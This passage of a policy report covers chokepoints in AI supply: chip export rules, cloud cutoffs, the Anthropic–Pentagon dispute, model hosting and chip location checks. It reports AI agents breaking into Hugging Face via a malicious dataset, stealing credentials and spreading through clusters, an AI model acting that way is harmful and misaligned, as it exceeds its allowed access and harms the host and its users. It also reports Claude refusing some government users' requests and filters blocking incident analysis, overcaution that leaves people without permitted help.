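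The rule also allows the Commerce Department to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, by restricting imports from them, lowering their standing in the export control system or blacklisting companies there. The United States can use the threat of these penalties to make other governments help with enforcement. It needs their help because the data centres are on their territory.

Malaysia has the most to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reported that, even before the rule came out, bankers were saying about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks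 US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to explain the licences and how the rule treats services to third parties. Companies found the rule unclear too, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) described calls for guidance and support.

Malaysia's harder problem is that it does not know where the chips are. On 1 December, Johari told parliament that regulators and customs lacked complete records of Nvidia's customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). He asked the United States for their names. In November, the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia responded by ordering the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with any of the seven. That order is fairly simple to follow because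 it lists the companies, but an order to avoid large Chinese customers in general would require the records that Malaysia does not have.

The new rule will slowly produce much of the list Johari wants. Foreign-owned buyers in Malaysia will have to appear in licence applications, and American-owned ones in the monthly reports. BIS could share both. Neither will cover chips that arrived before 19 November, which are the ones Chinese companies have been renting.

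Malaysia's cooperation also has limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would agree that American companies could send their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States, but would not let anyone stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the new restrictions. But the condition covers what Malaysian factories sell, while the November rule covers what data centres receive, so Anwar may have been describing a wider trade negotiation. On 6 December he called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said Malaysia was still negotiating. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) adds that he was working with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and wanted Southeast Asian countries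 to adopt a common position. That would make it harder to punish them one at a time, although Brazil would remain outside the group.

### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release with an unusual disclaimer. It describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. (The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

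The timing suggests that the White House had lost patience with the Commerce Department. The announcement came three days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Giving the work to other agencies would have bypassed officials whom Nvidia might have influenced.

The scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because the idea was much older. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people saying that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule, and suggests that doing so could help the department answer its critics. That account is hard to reconcile with the press release, unless the Treasury and the National Security Council took over a draft that Commerce had begun. BIS may also have used the disclaimer to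 tell Nvidia and its customers whom to blame.

Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS has to administer it. BIS staff will decide what counts as a linked data centre, judge the first applications from operators with Chinese customers, and choose how hard to look for operators that do not apply. Staff who disliked the rule could weaken it considerably by approving most requests. The officials who wrote it would have trouble noticing unless they asked for the licensing records, and the public would probably have to wait for another committee chairman to release those records.

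## Cutting off cloud and AI services

A company that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones, but a customer that loses a cloud account can lose its email, files and software the same day. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit all lost Microsoft services.

### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred American companies from providing services to him. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and his bank accounts, according to PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025).

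Accounts differ on who disconnected the email. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft did it because of the sanctions. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company never ended or suspended its services to the court. Both could be true, because Smith was talking about the court and not Khan's account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* mentions another version, in which Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan to a different provider. Techzine reports that Microsoft and the court were in contact throughout. Most likely, Microsoft disconnected one account with the court's knowledge so that it could keep serving everyone else.

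The court therefore seems to have had some notice, but appealing to Microsoft would have done little for Khan because the company could not lift the sanctions. He would have had to persuade the US Treasury or an American court. Microsoft is subject to American law, whereas ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request in 2022 partly because Ukraine had no authority over it. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Email works between providers, so he could switch without asking anyone else to do the same.

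### Nayara Energy goes to court

Nayara Energy runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and the European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Later that month Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook and Teams. Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

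No Indian or American law required the suspension. Nayara argues, as reported in Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services*, that EU sanctions were not binding in either country. But the sanctions do apply to business that companies do in the EU, where Microsoft has many customers, so its caution was understandable even if Nayara was right about the law.

Nayara called the suspension abrupt and unilateral. It hired the Indian company Rediff to provide email in the meantime and asked the Delhi High Court to restore the service. On 28 July the court told Microsoft to respond, and Microsoft restored everything two days later, before the hearing. Rediff (2025), which had a commercial interest in the story, reports that the judges closed the case but let Nayara return to court if the problem recurred. The judges did not have to decide whether Microsoft could enforce European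 sanctions against an Indian company in India.

The sanctions did more lasting damage through shipping, because Nayara could not replace a fleet of tankers within days, as it could its email. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says that the refinery had to cut production because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

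### An Israeli unit breaks Microsoft's terms

Microsoft acted against an Israeli military intelligence unit under its own rules, without a government order. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September.

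In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the Israeli defence ministry's files. The records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A cloud provider can measure how much storage a customer uses without knowing whether the files are payroll records or intercepted calls, so Microsoft might not have found the breach without journalists.

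Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry but announced no formal appeal. The unit had little need of one because it had apparently already moved the data out of the Netherlands. According to the Guardian's later report, excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the move took place within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. There is no sign that Microsoft's withdrawal of the service stopped the surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities.

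### Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies

AI developers can also refuse customers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did not sell in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred, with immediate effect, any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force Chinese-owned companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to help the Chinese military or to train competing models.

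No American law required Anthropic's rule at the time. The US government later set limits on renting chips that have a similar aim, but they apply only to large amounts of computing power, while Anthropic's rule covers even a small subsidiary that wants help writing emails.

Enforcing the rule is harder. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Like the limits on renting chips, the rule mainly stops honest companies. Customers who comply can switch to a Chinese model, which is much easier than finding a substitute for an Nvidia chip.

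### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk

Anthropic's limits on US military use of Claude led to a much bigger dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations.

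On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts.

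On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that it met the legal definition of a risk. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could do neither once the military had installed a model, and could not see what military users asked it. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce even its two restrictions, which were only contract terms. The government then argued that the company might supply a sabotaged new version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it. She also cited an email sent the day after the designation, in which the official who had called Anthropic hostile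 said that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### The appeals court disagrees

In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority noted that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority therefore considered Anthropic's influence over Claude a risk, whatever the company's motives. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions, and that notice after the decision was enough.

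The disagreement stems partly from the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilful control. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile acts carried out by deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

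Some of the majority's evidence looks weaker when compared with the California record. One set of refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, used by a public health agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question, and Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use.

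Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the Pentagon by arguing that it cannot plan operations with confidence if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but doing so does not require calling the company a security risk. The majority's reasoning would arguably apply even more strongly to Microsoft, which can disable a military customer's cloud services and had just done so in Israel.

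On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On 20 November, with no decision yet, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Other agencies can still use it, and so can military contractors in work outside those contracts, much as MeriTalk described in April.

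### How much has Europe moved?

Khan's loss of his email account made European governments worry that Washington could use American companies to switch off their services too. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs put together by a German state-owned company. The court has only about 1,800 workstations, and office software is one part of what it buys. JusticeInfo wrote in 2026 that the ICC still depended significantly on American technology companies for its daily work.

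The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved on a larger scale. In October 2025 it finished transferring more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. But in July 2025 Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that European providers had about 15% of Europe's cloud market, roughly the same as in 2022 and down from 29% in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70%. These estimates predate most of the responses to the Khan affair, and because they are shares of revenue, they give only a rough idea of how much computing work has moved.

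The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A customer can switch with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider must help to transfer its data. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. These rules should help a government that plans its departure, but they would not have helped Nayara much, because it lost its service before it had decided to leave. In April 2025 the European Commission also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to expand Europe's data centres and set common rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. The Data Act took three and a half years to go from proposal to application, so another law is unlikely to help Europe quickly.

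American companies have responded with promises and new products. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost the case. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. It has local staff and can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of Amazon.

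### What sovereign clouds still import

Amazon and other suppliers describe some of their cloud services as "sovereign", meaning that local law and local staff control the data and the machines. Sceptics reply that an American parent company still has to obey American courts. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets those courts demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French approval.

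European ownership removes much of that problem but leaves others. S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales, runs its own data centres with its own staff, but its cloud software comes from Google. Even providers that write their own software mostly buy processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The United States could block those sales, as it has done with China, and Europe has no supplier that could replace Nvidia.

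The sceptics are right that Europe cannot become independent this way, but some of these forms of dependence are more urgent than others. Khan lost his account at once. A European provider that could no longer buy Nvidia's chips could keep using the ones it had, perhaps for several years, while it looked for others. If Google stopped updating S3NS's software, the service could keep running, though it would become less secure as people found new flaws. A sovereign cloud therefore gives its customers time to find a replacement. That time is worth paying for if a replacement is likely to exist, as the state certificate authority did for Russia's banks.

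The time a customer gains by keeping a working copy is worth less with AI models, because they go out of date so quickly. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could neither change nor switch off, which is the kind of control many sovereign-cloud customers want. But the Pentagon still worried about what Anthropic might put in the next version.

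## Model hosting sites and open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep running it, even without an internet connection, after its host takes the file down. The Pentagon, by contrast, needed a contract to get a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off.

### Who hosts the models

Most developers publish on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the primary global platform for open weights since 2019. Each model has a repository, which is a folder containing its weights, the files for loading them and a description. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that let visitors use a model in a browser without downloading it.

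Civitai specialises in models that make images. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, holds mostly program code. Developers often put a model's software there and its weights on Hugging Face, because GitHub rejects files over 100 megabytes in ordinary repositories and a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Alibaba's ModelScope offers much the same service as Hugging Face inside China, where the government blocks Hugging Face.

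Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models at the end of 2025. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, since automated systems repeatedly download the same small models and nobody counts copies that users pass to each other.

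Hugging Face dominates model hosting because so many people already use it, but its service is not hard to replace. A developer who publishes elsewhere reaches fewer people, but the model file works just as well. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta never regained control of them.

### Counting models of real people

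Before 2025, Civitai was the main public source of models for making deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Most of these models are LoRAs, small add-ons that let a general image model depict one new subject without changing the general model's weights. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the Civitai models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that nearly all of these were meant to produce realistic images of a named person. From November 2022 to December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

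Tags depend on what uploaders choose to disclose, so the researchers also labelled 15,349 models by hand, all based on two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged each model by its name and description and left out those that few people used. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 models imitated real people (18%), compared with 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face (4%). For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not say how many models produce sexual images. Download figures also don't show how many images people made, because a single copy can make any number.

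Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages but not models that could make them, so an uploader only had to advertise such a model with a non-sexual picture to comply. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, but it seemed to act mainly when someone complained.

### What happened after Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The payment companies had no authority over AI models, but Civitai needed them to collect money from its users.

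Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models, and its users spent that time copying them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they organised on the chat service Discord and shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that people searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new location.

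Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had meanwhile recorded at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. That is consistent with the Oxford count, because uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models a month by December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000. 404 Media looked up the deleted models on the archive website and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

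Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules may also have been less clear than the Oxford researchers thought. The researchers read the consent requirement as covering these models, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned imitating a real person.

The ban therefore moved roughly a tenth of the models to one new host. At least that many survived, since other sites may have copies and people's own computers certainly do. But the figure is weak evidence of how much the models are still used. The best test would be to compare downloads of the copies with the earlier Civitai average of nearly 600,000 a month, and nobody has published that comparison.

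The ban probably reduced casual use. Someone browsing Civitai can no longer come across a model of an actress, and can find the copy on Hugging Face only if they know the archive exists. The British studies of pirate sites found that people gave up more often when the alternatives took more effort. Committed users lost very little, as they could keep their old models, train new ones, find the archive or go to other sites. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, found that makers of such images trade tools and advice across several platforms, with the more technically skilled gathering on sites such as 4chan.

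If Hugging Face had enforced the same ban, the copies would have been harder to find and the ban would probably have had a larger effect. Payment companies may have had less influence over Hugging Face, because it sells subscriptions to large businesses and depends less on hobbyists paying by card.

### Files that attack the people who load them

A host can also spread harmful software without knowing it. Many developers save their models in pickle, a file format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and an attacker can add instructions that may run a program of their choice as soon as a user loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, avoids this problem by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

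Developers have been slow to switch to safer file formats. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that most models on Hugging Face still used unsafe formats, and that developers were not accepting the conversions the site's own tool offered. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads until March 2025 and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Developers who converted a model often left the old file beside the new one, where a user could load it by mistake.

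Pickle seems to be less common in newer models. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular, recently created repositories and found pickle files in only 929 (9.3%). The studies used different samples, so comparing their figures does not show how fast pickle is disappearing, but most new popular models no longer seem to need it.

Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous instructions. Of the 8,859 files in the same study that had a scan result, it had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A warning on a third of the files is not much use, because people will learn to ignore it. A scanner can also miss instructions that an attacker has disguised, which is worse than giving an unnecessary warning.

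Neither safetensors nor a perfect pickle scanner would have prevented an attack in May 2026, because the malware was not in the weights. An impostor copied the description of a privacy tool that OpenAI had released and added a script that stole passwords from Windows computers. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the malware, reports that the fake was among the site's top trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it. According to CSO Online (2026), the company said that the fake had reached first place, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but that these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". There were therefore probably far fewer victims than downloads, but the attacker had also used Hugging Face's popularity ranking to advertise the fake.

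### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months later, Hugging Face itself was attacked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system got in through a malicious dataset, took passwords and keys for internal services, and spread through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified two OpenAI agents as responsible, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a stronger unreleased model. The agents carried out more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

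Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model. An intruder who replaced a few of the 200 most popular models would reach a large share of the site's users. Scanners that look for malicious code might also miss the attack if the intruder changed only a model's weights to make it behave badly in certain situations.

Digital signatures are the best defence against such a replacement. The developer computes a hash of the model's files, signs it with a private key that the host never sees, and publishes the matching public key. An intruder at the host could change the files but could not forge the developer's signature, so a user who checked it would detect the change. DigiNotar's intruder, by contrast, took over the machines that did the signing.

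The impostor could have signed the fake OpenAI tool with their own key, and a user who did not know which key was OpenAI's could not have told from the signature that the tool was fake. For websites, certificate authorities connect keys with names, and browsers reject bad certificates. Most software for loading models will open an unsigned model without a warning.

### American controls on weights

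The United States briefly had an export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS documents, it targeted advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

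To see how much that is, suppose that an H100 manages 400 trillion useful operations a second during training:

10²⁶ ÷ (400 × 10¹²) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach the threshold. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, roughly a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

The control would have applied outside the United States. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes a foreign direct product rule for weights, which covered a model trained abroad if the data centre used controlled chips. The rule still applied if the model was later modified. Companies from close allies could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure facility outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS also warned cloud providers that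 training such a model for most foreign customers carried a substantial risk of an illegal export, and told them to ask whether the customer planned to take the model abroad.

Published weights were exempt, whatever their size. US export rules generally exclude information that anyone can obtain, and requiring a licence would have been pointless for a file already on thousands of computers. But the exemption also let developers avoid the control completely by publishing. Few would publish just to escape the paperwork, because secret weights are very valuable, but the control did not stop a company that wanted to give its model away.

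The classification's removal in November 2026 changed little in practice, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had never enforced it. The United States mainly lost a legal tool for stopping an American developer from installing a private copy of its best model in a foreign data centre. Only a few parties have access to the weights at that stage, so it is about the last stage at which export controls on them could work.

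### China's draft and the House chairmen's report

China may control its models at the same point. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but does not cover letting foreigners use them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

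The exemption protects models already on Hugging Face. A new model does not become public until its developer releases it, so Beijing could apparently delay or refuse a licence for one that falls under the controls. Foreign users would notice fairly soon. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face's downloads in the year to March 2026, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), which uses the site's download data, found that they had overtaken American ones by August 2025. Interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Existing copies would keep working but would fall behind without new releases.

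On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report calling American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They found that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were choosing the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while the United States builds up open models of its own.

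Targeting federal contractors makes more sense than trying to make Hugging Face delete Chinese models, which would remain on ModelScope and on company servers. The security case is mixed. A Chinese model running on an American company's own machines does not need to send anything to China, and the Chinese government cannot switch it off. But the model could still contain hidden flaws that testing misses, and a company that builds its products around it may find it expensive to replace.

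The break-in at Hugging Face also gives a reason not to ban the models everywhere. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords from leaving its systems. A capable American open model might have worked as well, which supports the chairmen's wish for more of them.

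A contractor would also have to know which of its models are Chinese, and a model's name doesn't reliably show this. According to later Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, developers had built 151,448 models on the site from Alibaba's Qwen family and were adding around 200 more each day. An American startup may have modified and renamed one of these, and a contractor may have bought it as part of a larger product. The proposed ban would depend on records of what each model was built from, which now come mostly from what uploaders choose to disclose.

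### What a host can still do

Hugging Face can ask for those records when a developer uploads a model, and show users which parent model it came from and whether the publisher's identity is verified. Some uploaders would lie, as the Civitai archivists did about their models' purpose. But most companies have little reason to lie, and a buyer could treat a missing label as a warning.

A host can also avoid promoting harmful files in its rankings. If Hugging Face had kept uploads from unknown accounts off its trending list for two days, the fake OpenAI tool would probably have reached far fewer people. Honest newcomers would miss the days when a new model gets most of its attention, so a short delay for accounts with no history seems better than one for everyone.

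Records of deleted models would help hosting sites catch re-uploads. Civitai identified every model by its hash, which is the same for exact copies, so Hugging Face could check the hashes of new files against a list of those Civitai removed. Changing a single number in a file would defeat the check, but each uploader would have to know to do that. Civitai's experience with a narrower category suggests that checking uploads is worthwhile. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making images of child sexual abuse, and the Oxford researchers found no models on the site intended for making realistic images of children.

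These powers also give outsiders a reason to seek influence over the host. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model imitating the Chinese president's voice, citing another program's ban on political uses and the site's own rule against impersonation. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. If China had asked for the removal, users would have had no way to tell, though the inconsistency does not show that it did.

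Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, because the apps run on its own site. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics set up several Spaces to see what visitors asked for. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. It put the share targeting a minor at 6.7%. These figures cover visitors to the researchers' apps, not Hugging Face's users in general. The researchers also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces, and seven undressed a computer-generated person on request.

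A letter from Congress's Joint Economic Committee to Hugging Face's chief executive (2026) cites a further review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced and none checked what users asked for. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. Hugging Face could use a similar tool to find these apps and suspend them before more people use them. The owner of a suspended app could move it to another service if one were willing to run it, but users without a powerful computer of their own would have to follow it there.

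## Location checks and identity keys built into AI chips

Once a customer has an AI chip, its maker has little more control over it than Hugging Face has over a downloaded model. Some researchers and members of Congress want governments to be able to check a chip's identity and location after the sale. A few would go further and design chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licences. Such a system would create a new chokepoint inside the hardware, controlled by whoever held the keys.

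### How a chip identifies itself

Much of the machinery already exists because cloud customers wanted it. A hospital that rents an Nvidia H100 to process medical records, for example, needs to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. The H100 can provide an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity and state:

1. During manufacture, the factory fuses a secret key into the chip. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key, much as a certificate authority does for a website.
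2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, carries Nvidia's signature.
3. The hospital's software sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing that number and hashes of its firmware and settings. The number proves that the report is fresh.
5. The hospital's software traces the signatures back to Nvidia and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

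The attestation report does not show who owns the chip, where it is or what it is computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes how attestation might eventually let a developer prove to a regulator that it had run a safety test, or had stayed under a limit on computing power, without revealing the model. However, the systems Ansari reviewed could not yet attest to work spread across several chips, such as the training of a leading model.

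### Estimating location from delay

A location check adds a clock to this exchange. A landmark server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to return. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within (10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

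*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the American think tank IAPS, found this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Ansari reports the paper's estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more cautious. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and said the method's shortcomings had received too little attention.

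CSET still preferred delay-based checks to the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, explained the comparison to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. The result is strong, but any such model has to make assumptions about smuggling, which nobody can measure well.

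Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip remotely, so the November rule still depends on what data centre operators know about their customers.

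### A register of chips

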